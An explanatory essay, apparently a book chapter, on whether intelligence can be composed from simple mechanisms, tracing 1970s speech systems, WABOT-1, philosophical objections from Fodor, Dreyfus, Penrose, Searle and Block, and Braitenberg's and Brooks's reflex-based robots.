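In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a critical survey of artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but doubted the work meant to connect the two, which included building general-purpose robots. One of his main criticisms was that researchers had underestimated the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a system handles more things. Five different blocks can form a tower in 120 orders, ten blocks in about 3.6 million, and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion.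 A program that handles five blocks by trying every order therefore doesn't show that anyone can build one that handles fifteen.

Lighthill defended his view that year in a BBC television debate against Donald Michie, Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. McCarthy replied, there and in a review of the report, that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning. The record supports him. Three years before the report, Minsky and Papert had written that a typical theorem-proving program does well on a restricted body of knowledge, but "grinds to an exponential stop" as the restrictions are relaxed. They expected progress to come more from better-organised knowledge, which would let a program ignore most of the possibilities, than from faster search.

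Researchers had recognised the problem but not solved it, and in 1973 Lighthill fairly pointed out that the successes came from small worlds where people had supplied the relevant knowledge by hand. Speech was a better test because the combinations come from the signal itself.

### Speech: a blackboard and a network

The American speech programme had unusually clear targets. Raj Reddy recounts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a group of scientists proposed them in 1971, when almost nobody had experience with connected speech. They wanted a system that, within five years, would accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted subject. It should misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

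Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built two systems that took opposite approaches to combining knowledge. As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Hearsay-II kept its functions in independent programs called knowledge sources. One classified slices of sound, others recognised words or parsed phrases, and others predicted words that the system had not yet detected. They communicated only through a shared store of guesses, the *blackboard*, which had separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each guess had a position in time and a credibility rating. A knowledge source became eligible to run when a guess it could use appeared, and a scheduler chose the most promising action.

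Suppose the sound leaves it unclear whether a speaker said "tell" or "till", and later "brings" or "rings". Both guesses for each word go on the blackboard, which allows four phrases, such as "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings". If the grammar of the task allows a sentence to start with "tell" but not with "till", a parsing source can raise the rating of "tell", and the two phrases that start with "till" are eliminated. A chain of stages that had chosen "till" at the start could not have corrected the mistake later. But keeping alternatives open takes a lot of computation, because fifty such choices would produce about 10¹⁵ possible sentences.

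Harpy dealt with this by combining its knowledge in advance into one large network, which its builders compiled from the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the way neighbouring words run together. Every path through the network was an acceptable pronunciation of an allowed sentence. The program moved through the network from left to right, comparing the sound with stored templates. At each step it kept the best path so far and those that scored nearly as well, a group known as the beam, and discarded the rest.

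If a simplified version keeps 20 paths and each path splits in two at every step, it scores at most 40 paths per step and fewer than 2,000 over fifty steps. Harpy could discard the correct path if it scored poorly early on, so it could not guarantee the best answer. *The Harpy speech recognition system* (Lowerre, 1976) describes how the design came from a systematic comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. One of them, Dragon, searched every path through its network and still got 51 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks.

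Reddy's figures for the two finished systems compare with the targets as follows:

| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% | 16% with a simple grammar, 26% with a more complex one |
| Computing cost | 300 million instructions per second of speech | About a tenth of the target | 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy |

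Harpy met the targets on time, but its templates were tuned to individual speakers, and it recognised only sentences that its grammar listed in advance, in this case requests for documents. In a separate test on spoken digits, the error rate rose from 2 to 7 percent when 20 people shared one set of templates. For Hearsay-II, Erman and colleagues report correct interpretations of 90 percent of test sentences, which is better than Reddy's figures and right at the target's threshold. Reddy's figures came from about 100 sentences that the developers had also used as training data, so they may overstate the system's accuracy.

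Harpy is a partial answer to Lighthill because it shows that a program can control an explosion of possibilities without examining most of them, at least when people can write down in advance everything a speaker may say. That condition already limited the design, since Reddy thought it would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words, although he expected better use of memory to help.

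How Reddy's group found its design matters as much to the construction claim as the result. Reddy counted 10 to 15 design decisions with 3 to 10 options each, and estimated that these allowed between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices affected one another, so he thought nobody could evaluate one outside a complete system. The problem was therefore unlike Simon's safe, where each dial clicks when it is set correctly. The group built a series of complete but disposable systems, improving the weakest part each time. This took five years for one narrow ability, and the winning system no longer kept its different kinds of knowledge in separate parts.

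### WABOT-1 and the eighteen-month-old

A group led by Ichiro Kato at Waseda University in Tokyo tried to combine speech, sight and touch in one robot. They completed WABOT-1 in 1973, after many years of work on walking machines, as Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. According to Waseda's history of its robots, WABOT-1 could communicate with a person in Japanese, measure the distance and direction of objects with artificial eyes and ears, walk on two legs, and grip and carry objects using hands with touch sensors. WABOT-1 was close to the machine Turing described in 1948 and judged impractical.

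The same history is the usual source for a much stronger claim, that WABOT-1 had the estimated mental faculty of a child of one and a half. The history gives no test or score, and does not say who made the estimate or how. An engineer could have tried the robot on some tasks from the Bayley Scales of Infant Development, which appeared in 1969 and rate small children on tasks such as stacking cubes and following spoken directions, and reported which ones it passed. Without such results, the claim is an impression and weak evidence of the robot's abilities.

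A single mental age would be misleading even if someone had measured it. A machine that answers in complete sentences is ahead of an eighteen-month-old in speech, but may be far behind in recognising a cup from an unfamiliar angle. Waseda's description also mentions no ability to learn, whereas a child of that age learns new words.

A more informative measure would have been how often WABOT-1 could fetch an object when asked aloud. It would have to understand the request, find the object, walk to it, grip it and bring it back. If each of these five steps were as reliable as a stage in the vision example, the robot would still fail on almost a quarter of requests. Ernst had published a failure rate for a hand that only put blocks in a box. A similar figure for the whole robot would have tested the argument for composition directly, by showing how much performance was lost when the parts had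 to work together.

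## Philosophers on mindless parts and what they may leave out, 1968–1989

A designer could draw a plan of a robot like WABOT-1 with a box labelled "understand the request", one arrow in from the microphone and another out to the legs. The plan would look complete, but the box would contain the ability that the plan is supposed to explain. Philosophers call such a box a *homunculus*, Latin for "little man", and in the late 1960s some of them began to work out when a theory of the mind may use one.

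### The little man in the head

The usual example of the homunculus regress is vision. Suppose someone explains seeing by saying that the eyes form a picture and something in the brain looks at it. Whatever looks at the picture has to see, so it needs its own inner viewer, which needs another, and so on without end. Adding more viewers never explains how seeing works.

In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a little man who ties a person's shoes by following written instructions. Fodor argued that the instructions explain how the person ties their shoes. The little man was a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for the faculties that apply the instructions, and Fodor admitted that he knew of no correct theory specifying those faculties.

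Daniel Dennett turned this into a procedure in his book *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides it into evaluators, rememberers and other specialists, then divides each specialist into less clever ones until the jobs are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so the regress ends. William Lycan, whom Carrie Figdor quotes in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, described a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the whole person. Figdor lists three conditions that such explanations are supposed to meet: the parts' abilities must differ from the ability they explain, those abilities must be simpler, and the division must continue until no part needs any intelligence.

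The threshold units of 1943 can do Dennett's last job. To find the larger of two binary numbers of equal length, a machine compares their digits from the left and stops at the first place where they differ. The number with a 1 there is larger. For example, 0110 (six) and 0101 (five) first differ in the third place. Unit A in the exclusive-or network, which fires only when x is 1 and y is 0, detects this difference. Seven such comparisons are enough to pick the best of eight chess moves if each move already has a score. But the evaluator that scores the moves has most of the chess player's skill. It still has to be divided, and the procedure succeeds only if every branch ends in a mechanism.

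Lance Nizami rejects Dennett's answer in *Reductionism ad absurdum*. He holds that neuroscientists who work out what nerve signals mean are standing in for an inner reader, which would need its own brain. The objection is fair if the mind hasn't yet been divided into mindless parts, but it doesn't apply to the comparison above, because a threshold unit reacts to its inputs without reading them.

In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982), Elliott Sober asked why the parts have to be stupid. He argued that finding clever little men inside someone's head would help to explain how that person avoids walking into walls, but not what seeing is. Similarly, a parasite that digests food in an animal's gut may explain how the animal digested a meal, but not what digestion is. Figdor goes further and calls the ban on clever parts unnecessary. Scientists have applied the same mathematical model of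 learning by prediction to whole animals and to groups of nerve cells, and she thinks such models can make an ability less mysterious wherever it occurs. A builder can use a clever part, such as a ready-made speech recogniser, but to show that simple functions are enough, someone has to explain the recogniser too.

By 2008 Dennett thought he had ended the regress at least one step too early. He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and for influence over one another, whereas a computer's circuits get their power whatever they do. He still held that a machine could replace a neuron and that intelligent control is a computational process. But if neurons do compete, a faithful replacement may have to do more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

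### Builder and its agents

Marvin Minsky took the same approach to a child's building blocks in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the *Prologue*, he promised to show that a mind can be built from "many little parts, each mindless by itself", which he called agents. In *The World of Blocks*, an agent called Builder is in charge of making a tower.

Builder first turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower. It then turns on Add repeatedly until End determines that the tower is high enough. To add a block, Add uses Find to locate one, Get to pick it up and Put to place it on top. Get relies on Move and Grasp, Put relies on Move and Release, and all of them depend on See. Minsky's rule was to check at every step that no agent was itself intelligent. If an agent had to do anything complicated, he would replace it with a group of simpler agents.

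Minsky's example stops well above the level of switches, but it is easy to see how some of the agents could be completed.

| Agent | Job | A mechanism that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| End | Decide whether the tower is high enough | Add up the heights of the blocks and compare the total with the target |
| Grasp | Hold a block | Close the fingers until the pressure on both passes a threshold |
| Release | Let go of a block | Open the fingers until the pressure falls to zero |
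| Move | Take the hand to a chosen point | Run each motor until the remaining distance in its direction is zero |
| See | Recognise blocks in any light, from any angle | No simple mechanism |
| Find | Choose a block that is free to use | No simple mechanism |

End is simple because, as Minsky points out in *How Towers Work*, a tower's height depends only on the heights of its parts. If the blocks are 5 centimetres high and the target is 15, End stops the work after three blocks. Move is harder than the table suggests, since the hand also has to avoid the top of the tower and the child's face.

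A subtler problem is that Find might choose a block that is holding up the tower, which Grasp would then pull out. One remedy is a list of the blocks Builder has already placed, which Find must skip. This works if Builder made the whole tower, but not if the tower stands on a block that was there before. Find then has to identify which blocks support which. Minsky thought it would need to interpret what it sees in light of its own goal, and a part that can do that is nearly as clever as the child.

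Minsky knew the difficulty from experience, because Builder began as the program for MIT's block-stacking robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, he recalls that he, Papert and their students spent several years writing hundreds of small programs for the robot. When the vision programs didn't work well, they added programs that used the robot's fingers to check whether things were where they appeared to be. They came to wonder whether even a thousand such skills would let a child fill a pail with sand.

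From the outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside there are only switches turning one another on and off. Minsky concluded that the know-how lies in how the agents are related. He said they produce intelligence when joined "in certain very special ways", but the book doesn't specify most of them. A society of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, and its designer would have to decide what happens whenever two agents need the same hand.

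In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Push Singh of the MIT Media Lab tried to collect the parts of Minsky's theory that someone could program. Singh wrote that few people had tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky had presented it in fragments. The most common kind of agent is the *K-line*, which only turns on a particular set of other agents. When a child solves a problem, a new K-line connects to the agents that were active and can reactivate them later. A K-line is as simple as a switch with many wires, but something else has to do the much harder work of noticing that a new problem resembles an old one and choosing the right K-line.

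According to Singh, Minsky explained the mind by its great variety of mechanisms rather than by any basic principle, so he did not expect one missing principle to fill these gaps. Relying on variety makes the theory hard to test, because if a society of 1,000 agents fails, the theory's defenders can always say that it needs more. The theory would be easier to test if they predicted which new agents would fix which failures, the way slip detection fixed the egg gripper's failure to lift soup cans.

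### Control loops, and a comparison with life

A child building a tower has to notice it swaying while reaching for the next block, though a plan like Builder's suggests that agents work in turn. The philosopher Aaron Sloman made such simultaneous activity central to his account in *The Mind as a Control System* (1993). In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, somewhat as a belief follows the facts. The dial setting acts like a desire, because the heater warms the room to match it. Sloman thought a mind contains a great many such states, in loops that run at the same time and change one another. Some loops create new goals, for example, and others monitor or interrupt what is going on.

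In the child's case, one loop could hold the block while another monitored the tower and stopped the arm if the tower swayed. A third could make the hand move more slowly and carefully after the near miss. Sloman argued that the architecture, meaning the way the loops fit together, usually matters more than the mechanism inside each one. Such loops could be made with computation or in other ways. His account fits a moving body better than a list of instructions does, but the builder still has to find the right architecture. Sloman proposed comparing many possible designs instead of settling on one.

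Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for mindless parts in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* compares people who doubt that machines can be intelligent with the vitalists, who thought that living things needed something beyond ordinary chemistry. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought the influence of life on matter was infinitely beyond the reach of science. Biologists later used DNA, protein fibres and other parts that are not alive to explain much of what had puzzled him. Since brains are intelligent, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence is physically possible and that engineers can probably build it eventually. Minsky had drawn the same comparison in *The Mind and the Brain*, another chapter of his book.

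The comparison supports the possibility claim well, but it gives much weaker support to the construction claim. Biologists did not explain heredity by joining parts that Kelvin already knew about. They had to discover how DNA carries and copies information. Living things are made of ordinary matter, but chemists in Kelvin's day did not yet have all the ideas they needed to explain them. Intelligence could likewise be made of simple functions and still require ideas that we don't yet have.

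### Skills that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought people have skills that they cannot put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn that keeps the bicycle balanced depends on the square of the speed. In a simplified form, with r for the radius of the turn, v for the speed, g for the acceleration of gravity and θ for the angle of lean:

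r = v² / (g × tan θ)

A cyclist who rides at 5 metres a second and leans 5 degrees follows a turn with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed and the same lean, the radius is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

Hubert Dreyfus turned such examples into an objection to artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued that programs that manipulate symbols would fail because skill depends on bodily know-how, tied to the situation, that rules cannot capture. Dreyfus was therefore denying that such programs could have a capability. He thought they lacked a body that deals with the world directly instead of through a description. He later called expert skill a continuous coupling between body and world, in which perception and the environment change each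 other.

But a machine may be able to use a rule that a cyclist can't. The sociologist Harry Collins held that physics can fully explain riding a bicycle, and that people can't use the rules while riding only because they can't calculate fast enough. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), which reports his view, argues that there is a deeper obstacle, because if-then rules divide the world into separate cases, while the quantities involved in a skill vary continuously and affect one another. If a programmer divided each of six quantities into ten ranges, a complete table would need a million rules, and the bicycle would still jerk whenever a quantity crossed from one range into the next.

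This is a strong objection to programs made only of if-then rules, but simple functions can also be continuous. Polanyi's one-line formula covers every speed, and a controller could apply it, measure the result and correct the steering many times a second. The coupling that Dreyfus described is also a feedback loop, like the one between the egg and the gripper. If he was right about skill, builders could use his account to help decide what to connect.

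Dreyfus's critics enjoyed pointing out that he lost a game of chess to an MIT program in 1967. The next year, as Constructing Modern Knowledge recounts in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Papert published a detailed rebuttal subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. The chess game shows that a machine need not work the way an expert does to get a good result, but it is not evidence about bodily skill.

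Machines that learn from examples are a more serious challenge, since nobody has to write their rules. Schuering and Schmid, who revisit Dreyfus in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, credit such systems with handling images and text at human level. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding asks whether language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, have tacit knowledge, meaning rules that affect what the model does although nobody wrote them and the model does not store them as explicit statements. With this definition, researchers can investigate a philosophical question by changing a network's internal states and observing what happens.

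Collins now bases the objection on the community rather than the body. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Collins and Thorne argued in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge they acquire by talking in small expert groups. Language models currently have no access to those conversations, and Collins and Thorne attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down more of their discussions. One could test this by asking a model to judge new papers before any specialist had commented on them in writing. If it regularly agreed with the specialists' private verdicts, that would count against Collins and Thorne. Similarly, a robot that learned an unfamiliar physical skill as readily as a person would count against Dreyfus if he meant that no machine could do so, but not if he meant only that a machine would need a body to do it.

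### Reasoning that can draw on anything

Fodor had defended the use of little men in 1968, but in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that only some of the mind divides neatly into separate parts. He held that people hear speech and see objects using *modules*, which are fast, specialised and largely closed to the rest of what a person knows. For example, two lines of equal length with arrows at their ends pointing in different directions still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Working out what to believe can't be divided up this way, because any fact may turn out to matter. A detective may solve a burglary by remembering something about tides or orchids. How well a belief is supported can also depend on everything else the person believes.

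Fodor denied that builders know how to produce a capability, because they lack a way to find the relevant facts without searching through all the others. Someone who knows 10,000 facts could check each one separately, but those facts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. The argument is a particular problem for Turing's inference from the ear and the eye, because Fodor expected the division into parts to work there. On his view, a perfect speech recogniser would be no evidence that anyone could build a reasoner in the same way.

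The best reply is that people don't search everything either. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), the philosopher Peter Carruthers pointed out that a process may be able to draw on any fact while using only a few on each occasion. A quick, imperfect method of picking those few would explain both the detective's success and the many times people overlook the obvious. The blackboard in Hearsay-II worked somewhat like this, since any knowledge source could respond to any guess it could use. But programmers decided in advance which guesses each source could use, and Fodor's problem concerns connections that nobody has prepared.

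A builder could test Fodor's objection by giving a system problems that each depend on a fact from a distant subject, then doubling the number of irrelevant facts it stores. If the system found the right fact about as often as people do, and its running time hardly grew, it would either not need the missing principle or already use it. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a separate objection, questioning whether neural networks can recombine what they learn.

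### A truth that the program cannot reach

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a more radical claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that mathematical insight is not computable, so no arrangement of computable functions could have it. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program F produces every statement of arithmetic that human mathematicians can establish, and nothing false.
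2. Gödel's method yields a statement G that amounts to "F never produces this statement".
3. If F produced G, then G would be false. But F produces nothing false, so F never produces G, which means G is true.
4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So mathematicians can establish something that F cannot produce, which contradicts the first step.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can imitate. He suspected that physicists would find it in a future theory joining quantum mechanics and gravity. His is the only one of these objections that directly contradicts the possibility claim, at least for parts that a computer can imitate. He denied that such parts could produce mathematical understanding, which is a capability, although he also believed that it requires consciousness.

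The weak point is the fourth step. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that F never makes a mistake. Otherwise she knows only that *if* F makes no mistakes, then G is true, and a program can prove that as well. A program that matched all human mathematical ability would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether it makes mistakes. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in 1902. Turing had already noted in 1950 that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

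A list of theorems proved by a computer couldn't refute Penrose outright, because he doesn't deny that some program could prove each theorem on it. A computer simulation of a mathematician's brain that reasoned just as she did would be much stronger evidence against him. So would a finding that every brain process that affects her reasoning is computable. If physicists instead found a non-computable process in neurons and showed that mathematical skill depended on it, anyone building that skill from parts would have to include the process among them.

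### Answers without understanding

John Searle accepted for the sake of argument that a machine could have the capability, but denied that it would therefore understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a closed room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. The rules are so good that people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker, though he can't read a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he could run this one without understanding any Chinese.

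A program from the 1960s illustrates his worry on a small scale. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky describes Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems written in English. In one problem, the uncle of Bill's father is twice as old as Bill's father, who in two years will be three times as old as Bill, and their three ages add up to 92. If B is Bill's age, his father is 3B + 4 and the uncle is 6B + 8, so 10B + 12 = 92 and Bill is 8. STUDENT could set up such equations by treating "is" as "equals", but it did not know what an uncle was, or that age had anything to do with time.

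Minsky asked whether STUDENT was using tricks to avoid the real meanings, or whether meanings are themselves clever collections of tricks. He thought the meaning of "three" lies in the connections between different ways of recognising three things, such as counting them, matching them with another three or noticing a familiar shape. He also thought that something connected to only one other thing would hardly mean anything. On this view, STUDENT understood very little because it had so few connections, and a program with far more could understand more.

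Many critics answered Searle with what became known as the *systems reply*. On this view, the man in the room is like one of Dennett's little men, doing a simple job inside a much larger system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that the memorised program could be a second system in the same head, with knowledge he does not share.

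The *robot reply* bears more directly on machines that see and touch. In it, the program controls a robot with cameras and arms, so the character for "egg" is reliably connected with eggs, and the robot can fetch one when asked. Searle observed that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, because they add contact with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera sends him more symbols, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know what any of the symbols are for.

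The cameras and arms resolve one complaint about STUDENT, which had nothing to connect its words to the things they named. Whether they also produce understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding "egg" means being able to recognise, discuss and handle eggs, the robot has it, whatever the man inside knows. If it means a conscious grasp of the word, neither the man's ignorance nor the robot's success shows whether the robot has it.

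Dennett calls stories like Searle's "intuition pumps". In *Intuition Pumps*, he says the great ones in philosophy have been memorable and vivid but "technically full of holes". One hole in Searle's story is how slowly he would work. If each reply took a trillion simple steps and he did one a second, he would need about 32,000 years to answer a greeting, so it is hard to trust anyone's sense of what the whole arrangement would be like.

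Searle thought understanding required some causal power of the brain that a program alone cannot supply, much as a simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza. He left it to biology to identify that power, and allowed that an artificial machine with the same power could think. No test of fluent conversation or skilled handling could count against his argument, because he assumed the machine would pass. Evidence against it would have to come from the brain. If neuroscientists found that understanding depended only on the pattern of signals between cells, whatever carried the signals, Searle's causal power would not be needed to explain it.

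### A population acting as a brain

Two years before Searle, Ned Block had described a similar case in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined that the people of China each do the job of one nerve cell, communicate by two-way radio and together control an artificial body for an hour. The body behaves as if it had a mind. Block doubted that this system would feel anything, although it would have the same organisation as a brain. If it felt nothing, experience would need something besides the right organisation, though his example doesn't show what. Block, like Searle, allowed the system all its capabilities. He questioned only whether it had experience.

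The strongest reply is that a brain looks just as unpromising from the inside. Figdor recalls that in 1714 Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a building and finding only parts pushing one another, with nothing that explained a perception. A visitor walking among the neurons of someone with toothache would not find the pain either. So the failure to find experience among a billion radio operators is not evidence either way about whether the whole has it.

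Turing's idea of replacing a man part by part would not settle the matter. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with radio links to people in China, and she kept complaining of toothache, Block could say that a system with the same organisation would complain whether or not it felt pain. It would be more useful to compare what people consciously see with what their brains process without awareness. If the difference always depended on how signals affect one another, and never on the biology that carries them, Block's doubt would be harder to maintain.

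He returned to the question in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), where he argued that current theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that it requires particular biological mechanisms beneath the level of computation. He also pointed out that the case for conscious AI is stronger than the case for conscious simple animals if computations are what matter, but weaker if what matters is the biology that carries them out.

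## Robots built from layered reflexes, and a roboticist's doubt, 1984–2001

In his short book *Vehicles* (1984), the brain anatomist Valentino Braitenberg showed how much mental life a machine made of a few mindless parts could appear to have. The book describes a series of imaginary carts, the first of them simpler than Walter's tortoises. One early model has two light sensors at the front, two motors at the back that each drive one wheel, and a wire from each sensor to one of the motors.

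### Two crossed wires

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the cart and a little to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Each wheel's speed is 10 centimetres a second multiplied by the reading it receives. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel moves at 6 centimetres a second and the right wheel at 4, so the cart curves to the right, away from the lamp. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the speeds swap and the cart curves towards the lamp. Both readings rise as it approaches, so it speeds up until it hits the lamp.

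The wires can also slow the motors down. If each wheel moves at 10 × (1 − reading), the carts turn the opposite way and lose speed near the lamp. That makes four carts in all:

| Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | Near the lamp | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, speed the motors up | 6 | 4 | Away | Speeds up | A coward |
| Crossed, speed the motors up | 4 | 6 | Towards | Speeds up | Aggressive |
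| Straight, slow the motors down | 4 | 6 | Towards | Stops, facing the lamp | In love |
| Crossed, slow the motors down | 6 | 4 | Away | Slows down, facing away | An explorer |

Braitenberg meant these descriptions as a tease. An observer sees a cart turn towards a lamp, speed up and ram it, much as an angry animal would, but can't see the crossed wires that cause this behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his remark that people who analyse a mechanism "tend to over estimate its complexity".

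His remark implies that simple functions can do more than people expect, since behaviour that seems to need a mind may need only two wires. It also implies that an observer may be wrong about what the cart can do. If someone put a sheet of glass in front of the lamp, an angry dog would look for a way round it, while the crossed-wire cart would press against the glass until its battery ran out.

### Avoid, wander, explore

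*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes how Shakey, a Californian robot of the late 1960s, and its successors built a model of their surroundings, planned a path through the model and then tried to follow it. They used the most powerful computers available but were still very slow, mostly because perception and modelling took so long. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), the dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system.

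Brooks had written programs of this kind to move robot arms. In the interview *The Deep Question*, he recalls deciding that animals couldn't work that way, because an insect flies and navigates with only about a hundred thousand neurons, too few for that much symbolic algebra. He set out his alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). In the usual design, every stage has to exist before the robot can do anything. Brooks first built a complete robot that could only avoid objects. Without changing that part, he then added a layer that made the robot wander and another that made it explore. He called this a *subsumption architecture*, because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

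Each layer is a network of *finite state machines*. A finite state machine is in one of a small number of states, and it changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks found sixteen states more than enough for every machine he wrote. The machines send one another messages along wires, with no shared memory and no central controller. A message is lost if another arrives before the receiving machine reads it.

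The avoiding layer uses a ring of 12 sonars and treats every object they detect as if it were pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so an object half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one at a metre. The layer adds up these forces, and if the total is large enough, the robot turns and moves in the direction of the total force. A separate machine stops the robot when something is directly ahead.

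The wandering layer generates a new heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the total force. Suppose a wall one metre to the left pushes the robot to the right with a force of 1, and a chair two metres to the right pushes it to the left with a force of 0.25. If the new heading is straight ahead with a strength of 1, the robot sets off about 37 degrees to the right of that heading.

The exploring layer waits until the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It then looks for a distant open space and sends headings that lead there. The robot still swerves around obstacles on the way, so this layer measures how far the wheels have turned and corrects the heading.

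A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. *Suppression* replaces the messages going into a machine, and *inhibition* blocks the messages coming out of one. For example, the wandering layer suppresses the avoiding layer's order to run away, and the exploring layer inhibits wandering while the robot looks around. Both effects wear off after a set time, so if the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower one takes over again.

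The robot, which Brooks named Allen, spent several hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although he noted that people moving near it had been careful to go slowly. With only the avoiding layer switched on, two people could herd it through doors. Sometimes a faulty sonar reading gave it a goal on the far side of a wall, and it stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. The exploring layer then detected that the robot was idle and looked for a new goal.

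Allen could lose its exploring layer and still wander safely, unlike a robot built as a chain of stages. But exploring needed all three layers to work, so layering made failures less damaging without making the robot's highest ability more reliable. Brooks had listed eight levels of competence, the highest being the ability to reason about how objects behave and change plans accordingly. Allen reached the third, using sonar in place of an unfinished vision program.

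### Genghis, Herbert and Cog

*A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes Brooks's six-legged robot, Genghis, which weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it and another to lift it.

The robot's walking comes from a few reflexes. When a leg is raised, one reflex swings it forward and another then pushes it down. One machine in the network adds up the swing angles of all six legs and adjusts them until they sum to zero. So if one leg swings forward by 20 degrees, the other five each swing back by 4, which pushes the body forward. A final machine triggers the lifts, either three legs at once every 1.2 seconds or one leg every 0.4 seconds. No part of the network stores the position of the body.

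Brooks then added abilities one at a time without changing the machines already in place.

| Addition | Machines added | Total | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Holds the legs in position |
| Walking | 20 | 32 | Walks, but ignores the terrain |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Eases off a leg that is carrying too much load |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lifts a leg higher after it meets resistance |
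| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Raises the front legs before they hit an obstacle |
| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | 54 | Switches off force balancing when the body tilts steeply |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm moves nearby |
| Steering | 1 | 57 | Follows a slow-walking person |

The last row is good evidence for composition. Adding a single machine let a walking robot follow someone. The machine shortened the backward stroke of the legs on the side where the infrared sensors detected movement, and its signals to the legs controlled only how far they swung.

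Brooks also measured how much the robot rocked from front to back as it crossed a 5-centimetre-high obstacle. Over 12 seconds, force balancing reduced the standard deviation of the tilt sensor's readings from 3.59 to 2.33. But when the robot tilted steeply, the legs at the lower end carried more weight, so force balancing lifted them slightly and the body tilted further. The two pitch machines corrected this and reduced the standard deviation to 1.92, but someone had to notice the problem and design the fix.

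Some of the robots needed very little hardware. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving objects. Their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, which are as simple as the threshold units of 1943.

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered into people's offices and took empty drink cans from their desks. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system that measured the distance to surfaces in front of it, and an arm with 15 behaviours of its own. Herbert's behaviours never sent messages to one another. The laser system drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can. The arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the body had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

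Because each behaviour responded only to the current situation, a person could put a can straight into Herbert's hand and the arm would carry on from there. For the same reason, the hand would presumably have closed on a pencil. Brooks reported no success rate, so it is hard to tell how reliable the combined behaviours were.

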